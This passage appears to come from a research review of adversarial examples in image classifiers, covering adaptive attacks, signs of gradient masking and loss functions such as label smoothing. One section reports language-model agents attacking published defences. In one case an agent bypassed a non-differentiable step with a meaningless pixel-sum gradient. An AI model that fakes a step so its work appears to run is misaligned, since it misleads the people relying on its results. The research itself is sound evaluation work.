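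ME-Net deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Its designers attacked it with BPDA but did not average over the random deletions. Averaging the gradient over 40 deletions lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for an adversarially trained version. The same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone.

A third defence was tested much more carefully, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. It has one adversarially trained detector for each class, and rejects an image if the predicted class's detector gives it a low score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But only the predicted class's detector matters, so the attack could end up raising the wrong detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, fooling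 the classifier first and then that class's detector. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

In that case the fault lay in the attack's loss. Even its highest possible value did not guarantee a successful attack, so a better search method would not have helped. Tests of error-shaping objectives carry the same risk, because training with these objectives can change how cross-entropy relates to the predicted label. Label smoothing, for instance, changes the size of the logits and how probability is divided among the wrong classes.

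Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack on the complete defence and making it more complex only if it fails. They conclude that no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Athalye and colleagues say the attack must come after the defence's design is final. If the designers change the defence in response, they need a new adaptive attack, just as a revised model needs fresh test data.

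### Warning signs

A reader can often spot a failed attack in a paper's own results. Most of the signs below come from Athalye and colleagues.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | The many-step attack has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack | A white-box attacker has more information and could run the black-box attack too |
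| Accuracy stays above zero at a very large budget | At ε = 1 in the L-infinity norm, the attacker can replace the picture with any other |
| A much larger budget brings no more successes | The attacker has many more perturbations to choose from |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | A useful gradient should lead to them |
| Attacks of similar strength give very different accuracies, or the gain vanishes under another loss | The network is the same each time, so at least one attack has failed |
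| An adaptive attack does hardly better than one that ignores the defence | The adaptation has probably missed the mechanism that matters |

Several of the broken defences showed these signs from the start. With thermometer encoding and adversarial training, adversarial examples copied from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 used generative models, and its accuracy on MNIST stayed above zero even at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn any digit into plain grey. Random perturbations reduced its accuracy to below 50% after a few thousand tries. Its predictions varied so much that it misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the model made a mistake.

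A large gap between losses gave away the 2019 defence that Croce and Hein attacked with both cross-entropy and targeted DLR.

Masking can also occur in an undefended network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied small ballot-reading networks. After ordinary training, rounding often made their outputs exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. This produced zero gradients in two of the networks. On a third, Auto-PGD did not become steadily more effective as the budget grew. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. The standard version would not have worked because it uses the third-highest logit, and these networks have only two classes.

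Researchers can also test the gradient directly. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress an image to remove the perturbation. For one of them, attacks using random noise in place of the gradient worked about as well, which suggests that the real gradient was useless. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence, compared the gradient with the measured change in loss over tiny steps in ten random directions per image. The two agreed closely, which makes a faulty gradient unlikely. However, the longest step had an L2 length of only 0.01, while a perturbation that uses the full L-infinity budget of 4/255 on a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 600 times as long. A loss function shaped like a staircase would pass this test almost everywhere, because the gradient and the measured change would both be zero on the flat parts.

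Some researchers have turned the warning signs into formal checks. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, applies four:

1. PGD must succeed at a very large budget.
2. A black-box attack must not reach a higher loss than PGD.
3. The loss must not fall as the budget grows.
4. PGD must reach a higher loss than a random perturbation.

The study claims robustness only for models that pass every check. All 50 test cases passed, but each used a single image, and the third check could hardly fail because the loss reported at each budget takes into account the best perturbation found at any smaller budget. In separate PGD runs at each budget, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40 distinct cases.

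Passing such checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied detects adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and measuring how the logits change. They saw no clear warning signs in the paper on this defence, where the claimed detection rate was 71.4%. They reduced that rate to zero by altering each image until its logits, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class.

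A paper that reports several attacks also needs to combine the results image by image, as AutoAttack does, counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose the model classifies 60% of images correctly under each of two attacks. If the attacks succeed on entirely different images, the model classifies only 20% correctly under both, so reporting the lower of the two accuracies, which is still 60%, would triple the apparent robustness.

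### How far can evaluation be automated?

AutoAttack automates the standard attacks but does not adapt to a defence. A natural next step is a program that warns when gradients are unreliable, and Talluri released one in April 2026 as part of Auto-ART, a testing framework. The program measures the average size of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and how much slight noise in the image changes the gradient. It flags a model if at least two of these measurements exceed their thresholds.

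The detector caught about 11 of 12 setups with known masking (92%). Talluri chose the gradient-size threshold to reach that rate on those same setups, so the rate is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on new defences. Talluri tuned the thresholds on CIFAR-10 models and acknowledges that the gradient measure is less informative when a defence has non-differentiable parts.

The gradient measure is also questionable. It counts an average gradient length above 0.1 as a sign of masking, so it would miss masking caused by a flat loss, where the gradient is near zero. It also conflicts with *DRIFT*, which took a median length of 1.67 as evidence of healthy gradients, although the two used different datasets.

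Language-model agents can go further, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. They searched 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code, but could run the code for only 46, which gave 51 implementations because some papers had several. They added 24 simplified defences from a teaching course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

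The agent works through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend that to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences, respectively. Most failures came before any attack began. In one case, the model got past a non-differentiable step by writing a gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels. It never found a fix when obfuscated gradients made PGD fail. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

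Results improved within months. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, gives these success rates:

| Agent | Simplified defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first two agents did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Success on exercises therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful an agent will be on research code. A score of 100% may be impossible, because a defence can be robust enough that no known attack halves its accuracy. The network from Mądry's team, for example, keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack.

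An agent's successful attack on a defence is conclusive because anyone can check the altered images, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, particularly if the agent never got the code to run. Nobody appears to have published scores on this benchmark for models from 2026, which would probably do much better. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

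## Why do adversarial examples exist, and which wrong classes do they lead to?

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. The best-known explanations are the nearly linear way networks add up their inputs, predictive patterns in the data that people cannot see, and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Each has some evidence for and against it. Whatever puts a picture of a cat close to a decision boundary may also determine which class is on the other side, and therefore which wrong class an attack leads to.

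### Many small changes in a nearly linear model

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial examples to the classifier's linearity, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large shift in the score. The more pixels an image has, the larger that shift can be. The paper also found that as an image moved steadily in the FGSM direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances, so the wrong regions are broad. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier guessed that these regions were tiny pockets, so rare that test images almost never land in one, yet so densely scattered that every image has one nearby.

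This explanation predicts that different networks will make the same mistakes, because they learn similar weights for the same task. The paper tested this by generating adversarial digits with a deep MNIST network and running a simple linear classifier on them. When both were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, whereas random choices among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. Combining twelve networks into an ensemble hardly helped. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

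Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the shift an attacker causes need not grow relative to it. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, an attacker needed an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the digits easier to attack.

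They also invented two classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary. A person would also place that grey picture between the two classes.

Their own explanation is that training leaves the decision boundary free to tilt in directions along which real images hardly vary. Suppose that *x*₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while *x*₂ always lies between −0.01 and 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of *x*₁ is right every time, and the point (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from its boundary. A classifier that uses the sign of *x*₁ + 50*x*₂ has the same perfect test accuracy, because 50*x*₂ never exceeds 0.5 in size, but lowering *x*₂ by only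 0.02 takes the point (1, 0) to its boundary.

Tanay and Griffin reduced the tilt in linear classifiers by penalising large weights more heavily. However, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* found that general-purpose regularisation gave deep networks no significant protection. Linearity can't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks, because PGD finds some that FGSM misses.

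### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are fragile because they have learned real patterns in the data that happen to be easy to alter. Take two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and let a feature be any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if

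E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

which means that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker:

E[min over permitted δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify images, but small changes to an image can make it misleading. For instance, a faint texture might appear in most photographs of cats but be so weak that an attacker can reverse it without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

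To test this, the team built new training sets. For the first, they took a training image *x* and altered a second, randomly chosen image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for both. They then gave the altered image the label of *x*. Because the starting image was random, only features that the adversarially trained network uses should predict the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way with an ordinary network.

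*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show accuracy under 100 steps of targeted PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 3/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
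| Ordinary training, images built with a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary training, images built with an ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Changing only the images therefore gave a network substantial protection against small perturbations, even though it was not trained on adversarial examples. This protection almost disappeared at a perturbation size of 8/255.

In the more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels look wrong. They perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled the image as that class. The target was random in one version and always the next class on the list in the other, where every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". They then tested the new networks on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

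The networks did far better than chance, which is 10%. In the replication, accuracy was 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. The second result is lower, but it is stronger evidence that the networks learned from the perturbations. A network that had learned from the visible animals would call a real cat a deer and get every test image wrong. In a forum discussion of the original paper, its first author, posting as andrew_ilyas, reported that the networks matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones. So they must have learned something about real deer from perturbations added to pictures of cats.

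### Two kinds of adversarial example

The relabelling experiments show that some adversarial perturbations contain useful patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that others may not. Preetum Nakkiran demonstrated in 2019 that some do not, by making adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues relabelled such examples and trained on them, test accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with shifted targets, about the same as guessing. They call these examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

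To estimate how common bugs are, the team trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. They measured how much an adversarial perturbation changed the copies' average output, then divided by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it barely changes their output. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples scoring below 0.10.

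| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, then, attacks on an ordinary network almost always exploit patterns that other networks share. Bugs matter mainly at small budgets. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and the team expects a continuous range between the two kinds, but they also behaved differently in a separate test. After random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. Of the examples made to fool only one network, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% returned to the correct class.

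The two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy at that size from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the network remained defenceless at 8/255, and the average L-infinity change needed to manipulate a shared pattern stayed at about 3.3/255, compared with 13/255 for an adversarially trained network.

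*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful. It also interprets the poor results from "robust" training sets as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found a different cause. Most successful attacks on a network trained on such a set exploited shared patterns, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again from the filtered images. A training set therefore can't fully determine which features a network learns.

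### Geometry in thousands of dimensions

A more pessimistic explanation is that any classifier must have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough dimensions. The argument relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills a fair share of the space. If the images that a classifier does not label "cat" fill at least half the space, almost every cat image is near one of them.

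A 2019 theorem by Shafahi and co-authors makes this precise. Let images be points in a cube with sides of length 1, and let *U* be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the classifier assigns less than half the cube to that class, a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

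1 − *U* · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

If a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, *U* would be 1. With ε = 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, the probability would be at least 99.999%.

Real classes are very different. If each of the 3,072 values used only 99% of its range, the density would rise to 0.99⁻³⁰⁷², or about 26 trillion, and the formula would give a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured real image classes and found that the share of the space a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. This breaks the assumption behind most of these theorems. Earlier work had shown that some confinement of this kind is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but not sufficient.

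Attacks did become easier at higher resolution, however, when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large photographs to a range of sizes and trained several kinds of network on each. The smallest distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as the images grew. The result may differ from the one for enlarged digits because stretching a 28-pixel digit adds no new detail, while a larger photograph has fine detail that a network can learn to depend on. The digits experiment also used linear classifiers. The researchers leave open whether the cause of the trend lies in the geometry of the data or in how networks are built.

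They also found that targeted attacks, which force one chosen wrong class, required only slightly more distortion than untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class. The gap narrowed as resolution increased. On MNIST, by contrast, Carlini and Wagner had needed a much larger change to reach the hardest wrong class than the easiest. In large images, the other wrong classes seem to be only a little farther away than the nearest one.

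Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, instead change the geometry inside the network. They train one layer at a time, controlling how far apart images of different classes lie relative to images of the same class. Accuracy fell more slowly under attack than with ordinary training, but they tested only FGSM and random noise, so the advantage might disappear under PGD.

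### How much of image space does a network call "cat"?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the network's classes rather than the data's. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, mainly with the participation ratio:

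(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Equal variance in three directions and none in the others gives 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5.

Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of about 10. The set of inputs that an ordinarily trained network confidently assigns to a class has a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Most of these inputs look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The mismatch is larger for an ordinary ImageNet network, where the set has over 130,000 dimensions and real photographs have about 20. CLIP's ratio was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

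A set with so many dimensions comes close to every point in the space. In a simplified model where the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid, each dimension it lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. That squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions, compared with a squared distance of 512 between two random images. If the network's "cat" set comes close to every image, that includes images of dogs.

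Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, the dimension of each class's set fell as robust accuracy rose. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class. The most robust networks averaged about 250, roughly 25 times the figure for natural images. In one of these, with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and samples from those three sets were recognisable as the animals. Sets with lower dimension were also farther from random noise.

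Two features of the method could exaggerate the link. First, the search starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and the measured dimension stays high, so the measurement partly reflects fragility itself. Second, the confidence threshold is fixed at 0.9, but robust networks average only 60% to 70% confidence on test images they classify correctly, so their sets exclude many ordinary photographs. Dividing any network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would also shrink its sets without changing any labels. The correlation is clear, but no one trained these networks to have low-dimensional sets, so it does not establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

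### Untargeted attacks end in a few wrong classes

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues recorded which wrong labels an attack produces in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They attacked 19 networks built to resist perturbations, using untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and averaged the confusion matrices. The table shows six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each with about 1,000 test images. The counts include images that the networks misclassified before any attack.

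| True class | Images misclassified | Most common wrong class | Its share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 725 | Dog | 34% |
| Deer | 651 | Frog | 31% |
| Bird | 596 | Deer | 31% |
| Dog | 549 | Cat | 44% |
| Plane | 362 | Ship | 45% |
| Car | 225 | Truck | 60% |

The top three wrong classes account for 72% of the errors on cats and 82% of those on cars, whereas an even split among the nine wrong classes would give any three of them 33%. Confusions mostly run both ways, between classes that look alike or share a background, such as planes and ships against blue, or deer and frogs against green. The same images also tend to be vulnerable across networks. Of the 10,000 test images, the 17 most robust networks all misclassified 2,471 under attack and all withstood the attack on 3,319.

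An attacker may still be able to reach a class where attacks rarely end. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives an extreme case using images of pure noise. Among the noise images that a CIFAR-10 network labelled confidently, half were labelled "frog" and none were labelled "airplane" or "truck". But one gradient step aimed at "truck" succeeded every time, and one aimed at "airplane", the hardest class, succeeded 24.7% of the time.

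Schwinn and colleagues suspected that ordinary attacks were missing adversarial examples in the neglected classes. Running a targeted attack on every class would find them but takes much more computation, so they designed a loss called Jitter to vary the direction of a single attack:

1. Divide the logits by the largest of their absolute values, multiply by 10, and apply softmax. This prevents very large or very small logits from stalling the attack.
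2. Add random noise to the resulting probabilities at every step, so that different wrong classes come to the fore.
3. Increase the Euclidean distance between the noisy probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.
4. Once the label changes, also reduce the size of the perturbation.

Jitter beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 networks. The median gain over the best of the three was about half a percentage point, so on most networks the usual attacks had missed few adversarial examples. The gain was much larger on two networks. On one, from 2020, accuracy was 52.33% under cross-entropy, 21.33% under DLR and 7.54% under Jitter, and more steps and restarts reduced it to 1.03%. Rescaling the logits produced most of that drop, but the noise alone accounted for more than ten points. On the other, the DLR attack had never produced the labels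 "car" or "truck". Jitter reached more classes and lowered accuracy from 51.29% to 47.85%.

### Features that classes share

Cars and trucks both have wheels, which may be why networks confuse them, but wheels also help to tell a car from a frog. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies how networks use such shared features. A network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features. For an image of a given class, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight in the logit for that class. Wei and colleagues listed these contributions for attacked test images, averaged the lists within each class, and compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The sum of the positive similarities between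 different classes measures how much the network relies on shared features.

During adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this measure rose and fell with robust accuracy:

| Stage of training | Shared-feature score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Epoch 108, the most robust | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Epoch 200, the last | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Wei and colleagues propose that robust overfitting happens because the network stops using features that classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. In their account, any feature that narrows down the possible classes lowers the loss early in training. Later, when the loss on the training images is already low, relying on wheels makes it harder to reduce further, because wheels raise the truck logit on every picture of a car, while the label gives truck zero probability. The network therefore drops wheels in favour of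 features unique to cars, such as the shape of the roof, and has fewer other features to rely on when an attacker disturbs those.

They prove a version of this for three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature present in an image has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the attacker can change each feature by ε. A feature shared with one wrong class helps to rule out the other. But the loss depends only on the wrong class with the highest score, so the benefit of the two shared features is limited by the weaker one. The weaker one averages μ − σ/√π, and an attack reduces the benefit by 2ε. Training therefore gives shared features no weight once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, but keeps the class's own feature until ε reaches μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, those limits are about 0.36 and 0.5. Between these limits, training discards the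 shared features, even though a second theorem shows that keeping them would make correct answers under attack more likely.

Softer labels raise the lower limit, because the network is penalised less for giving the truck some probability. Wei and colleagues tested this with knowledge distillation, where the network learns partly from a teacher network's probabilities. The shared-feature score then stayed about the same from the most robust epoch to the last, and robust overfitting was milder. Distillation changes other things as well, so this doesn't prove that the shared features were responsible. The memorisation of hard images that Lee and colleagues found could be part of the same process, since a network that has memorised a picture no longer needs the wheels in it to classify it.

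### Closing one wrong region

An untargeted attacker needs to reach only the nearest wrong class. Suppose the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier label a picture of a cat as a dog is 5/255, with 6/255 needed for a frog, 7/255 for a deer and 20/255 for a truck. If a training loss moves the dog boundary out to 15/255, the attacker can still reach frog at 6/255, so an attack limited to 8/255 still succeeds. Moving the truck boundary doesn't affect this attacker, although it may prevent a more harmful mistake.

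The confusion matrix from Schwinn and colleagues puts an upper bound on the benefit of preventing one type of error. If training stopped every cat from being classified as a dog, and none of those images were assigned to another wrong class, errors on cats would fall from 725 to 482 per thousand. Preventing cars from being classified as trucks would likewise cut errors on cars from 225 to 90 per thousand. The actual reductions would probably be smaller, because an attack that can no longer reach the dog region will often reach another, such as the frog region. If the distances to different wrong classes become more similar in larger images, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found, attacks should be able to switch classes more easily, and gains measured on MNIST or CIFAR-10 may shrink on full-size photographs.

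A loss that pushes two classes apart could also do harm by discouraging the use of features they share. Penalising "truck" on pictures of cars could train a network to ignore wheels, which might move the truck boundary further away but bring the ship boundary closer. An error-shaping loss can improve untargeted robustness only if it moves the nearest boundary outwards without pulling another one in, so tests have to include attacks towards every wrong class, including those the loss was not designed to control.

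## Does evening out the wrong-class probabilities make a classifier robust?

Spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes has by itself done little for robustness. Several training losses with this effect scored well against weak attacks in 2019 and 2020, but most or all of the gain disappeared under stronger attacks. Soft labels help a little in adversarial training, though probably for a different reason.

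### Complement entropy

In *Complement Objective Training*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that a network makes fewer mistakes if no single wrong class has enough probability to "challenge" the true one. Cross-entropy does nothing to ensure this. If a network with three classes gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the cross-entropy is 0.51 whether the wrong classes have 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.2 each.

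Complement entropy measures how evenly the wrong classes share the remaining probability:

*C* = −Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, summed over the wrong classes, where *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*_y)

Dividing each wrong-class probability by 1 − *p*_y makes the shares add up to 1. For wrong-class probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and *C* is 0.56. For 0.2 and 0.2, both shares are 0.5, and *C* reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.69.

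Complement objective training updates the weights twice at each step, once to lower the cross-entropy and once to raise the complement entropy. This takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary training. The method reduced the average error of a ResNet-110 (a common convolutional network) on clean CIFAR-10 images from 7.56% to 6.99%.

The team claimed robustness only against one-step attacks. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, the same network's error fell from 62.23% to 52.72%. But adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained network and transferred to this one caused an error of 54.96%, so the black-box attack was stronger than the white-box one. This happened with all five architectures tested, and it is a standard sign that the white-box attack has failed.

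Chen and colleagues' white-box attack followed the sum of two gradients, one for each training objective. They suggest that the complement gradient may have pushed the attack away from the direction that raises cross-entropy. If so, the network looked more robust partly because the attack was badly aimed.

### Guided complement entropy

Complement entropy can't replace cross-entropy, because it ignores the true class. It has the same value whether the true class has a probability of 0.9 or 0.2, as long as the wrong classes are equal. Largely the same team combined the two aims in a single loss, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, call GCE:

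*L*_GCE = −*p*_y^α · *C* / log(*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of classes, and training minimises the loss. The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which would have to be maximised. Dividing by log(*k* − 1) keeps the loss between −1 and 0 for any number of classes.

The guiding factor, *p*_y^α, controls how much the network is rewarded for evening out the wrong-class probabilities. The reward is small when the network gives the true class a low probability, *p*_y, and grows as *p*_y rises. The table shows this effect for three classes with α = 1/3, the value used in the robustness tests.

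| True class | Wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Complement entropy | GCE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.56 | −0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.69 | −0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.61 | 0.69 | −0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.69 | −0.97 |

GCE therefore rewards both a correct answer and even probabilities across the wrong classes, and it needs only one update per step. Its clean error depends on α. On CIFAR-10, it was 7.18% at α = 1/3 and 9.18% at α = 1/2, compared with 7.99% for cross-entropy.

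Chen and colleagues then attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 0.04, or about 10/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack in the last row has no fixed ε.

| Attack | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with GCE |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| Ten steps from the original image | 0.25% | 19.59% |
| 40 steps with momentum | 0% | 15.44% |
| PGD, 40 steps from a random start | 0% | 5.91% |
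| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 0% | 0.8% |

The advantage shrinks from 26 points to 6 when the attack changes from FGSM to PGD. This is probably because GCE changed the loss near each image so that the first gradient became a poor guide to adversarial examples. If GCE had instead moved the decision boundaries beyond the perturbation budget, PGD's better search would not have helped the attacker so much.

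The momentum attack, which adds past gradients to the current one, gives clearer evidence that an attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. When the budget rose from 0.04 to 0.2, accuracy under this attack fell only from 15.44% to 12.69%. But PGD had fooled the network on about 94% of the images at 0.04, and those perturbations are also allowed at 0.2. The momentum attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images at 0.2.

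Replacing cross-entropy with GCE in the weight updates of adversarial training barely improved robustness. Accuracy under PGD rose from 41.50% to 41.57% at ε = 0.04, a gain of seven images out of 10,000, and from 12.93% to 13.16% at ε = 0.08. Adversarial training already penalises whichever wrong class the attack makes more probable, so evening out the wrong-class probabilities may have little further effect.

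### Label smoothing

Label smoothing encourages a model to spread probability evenly over the wrong classes by changing the training labels. With a smoothing factor α and *k* classes, the target is 1 − α + α/*k* for the true class and α/*k* for each wrong one. For ten classes, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01 when α = 0.1, and 0.19 and 0.09 when α = 0.9.

Let *M*ᵢ = *z*_y − *z*ᵢ be the true class's lead over wrong class *i* in logits. The smoothed loss is

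log(1 + Σ exp(−*M*ᵢ)) + (α/*k*) Σ *M*ᵢ

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which always falls as the true class's lead grows. The second penalises large leads. The two balance when the true class leads every wrong class by the same amount. This lead is log(0.91/0.01), or 4.5, at α = 0.1 and log(0.19/0.09), or 0.75, at α = 0.9. Smoothing therefore makes the wrong-class probabilities equal but also brings them all closer to that of the true class.

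Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that label smoothing improved robustness on three datasets under four attacks, including Carlini-Wagner. They acknowledge in a footnote that more Carlini-Wagner iterations would have broken two of the networks.

Goibert and Dohmatob also tried other ways of distributing the probability taken from the true class. One gave all of it to the least likely wrong class, and another gave all of it to the most likely wrong class. The second is the opposite of evening out, but they found no major differences between the methods. If evenness had produced the gains, favouring the most likely wrong class should have removed them. The comparison isn't perfect, because the most likely wrong class can change during training, but it suggests that the gains against these attacks came from something else, such as smaller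 logits.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, ran a much harder test of label smoothing on its own. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images with α = 0.9, the value that gave the best result under PGD, and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. They ran the same attacks on a network trained with Mądry's objective.

| Attack | Label smoothing only | Adversarial training |
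|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD with diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images copied from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Under PGD, smoothing beat adversarial training by more than 20 points and required no extra computation. The attack in the second-to-last row differs from PGD mainly in where it starts. It runs 20 times, each time first moving the image so that the logits change in a random direction. This attack fooled the smoothed network on almost every image, while the adversarially trained network lost only about two points.

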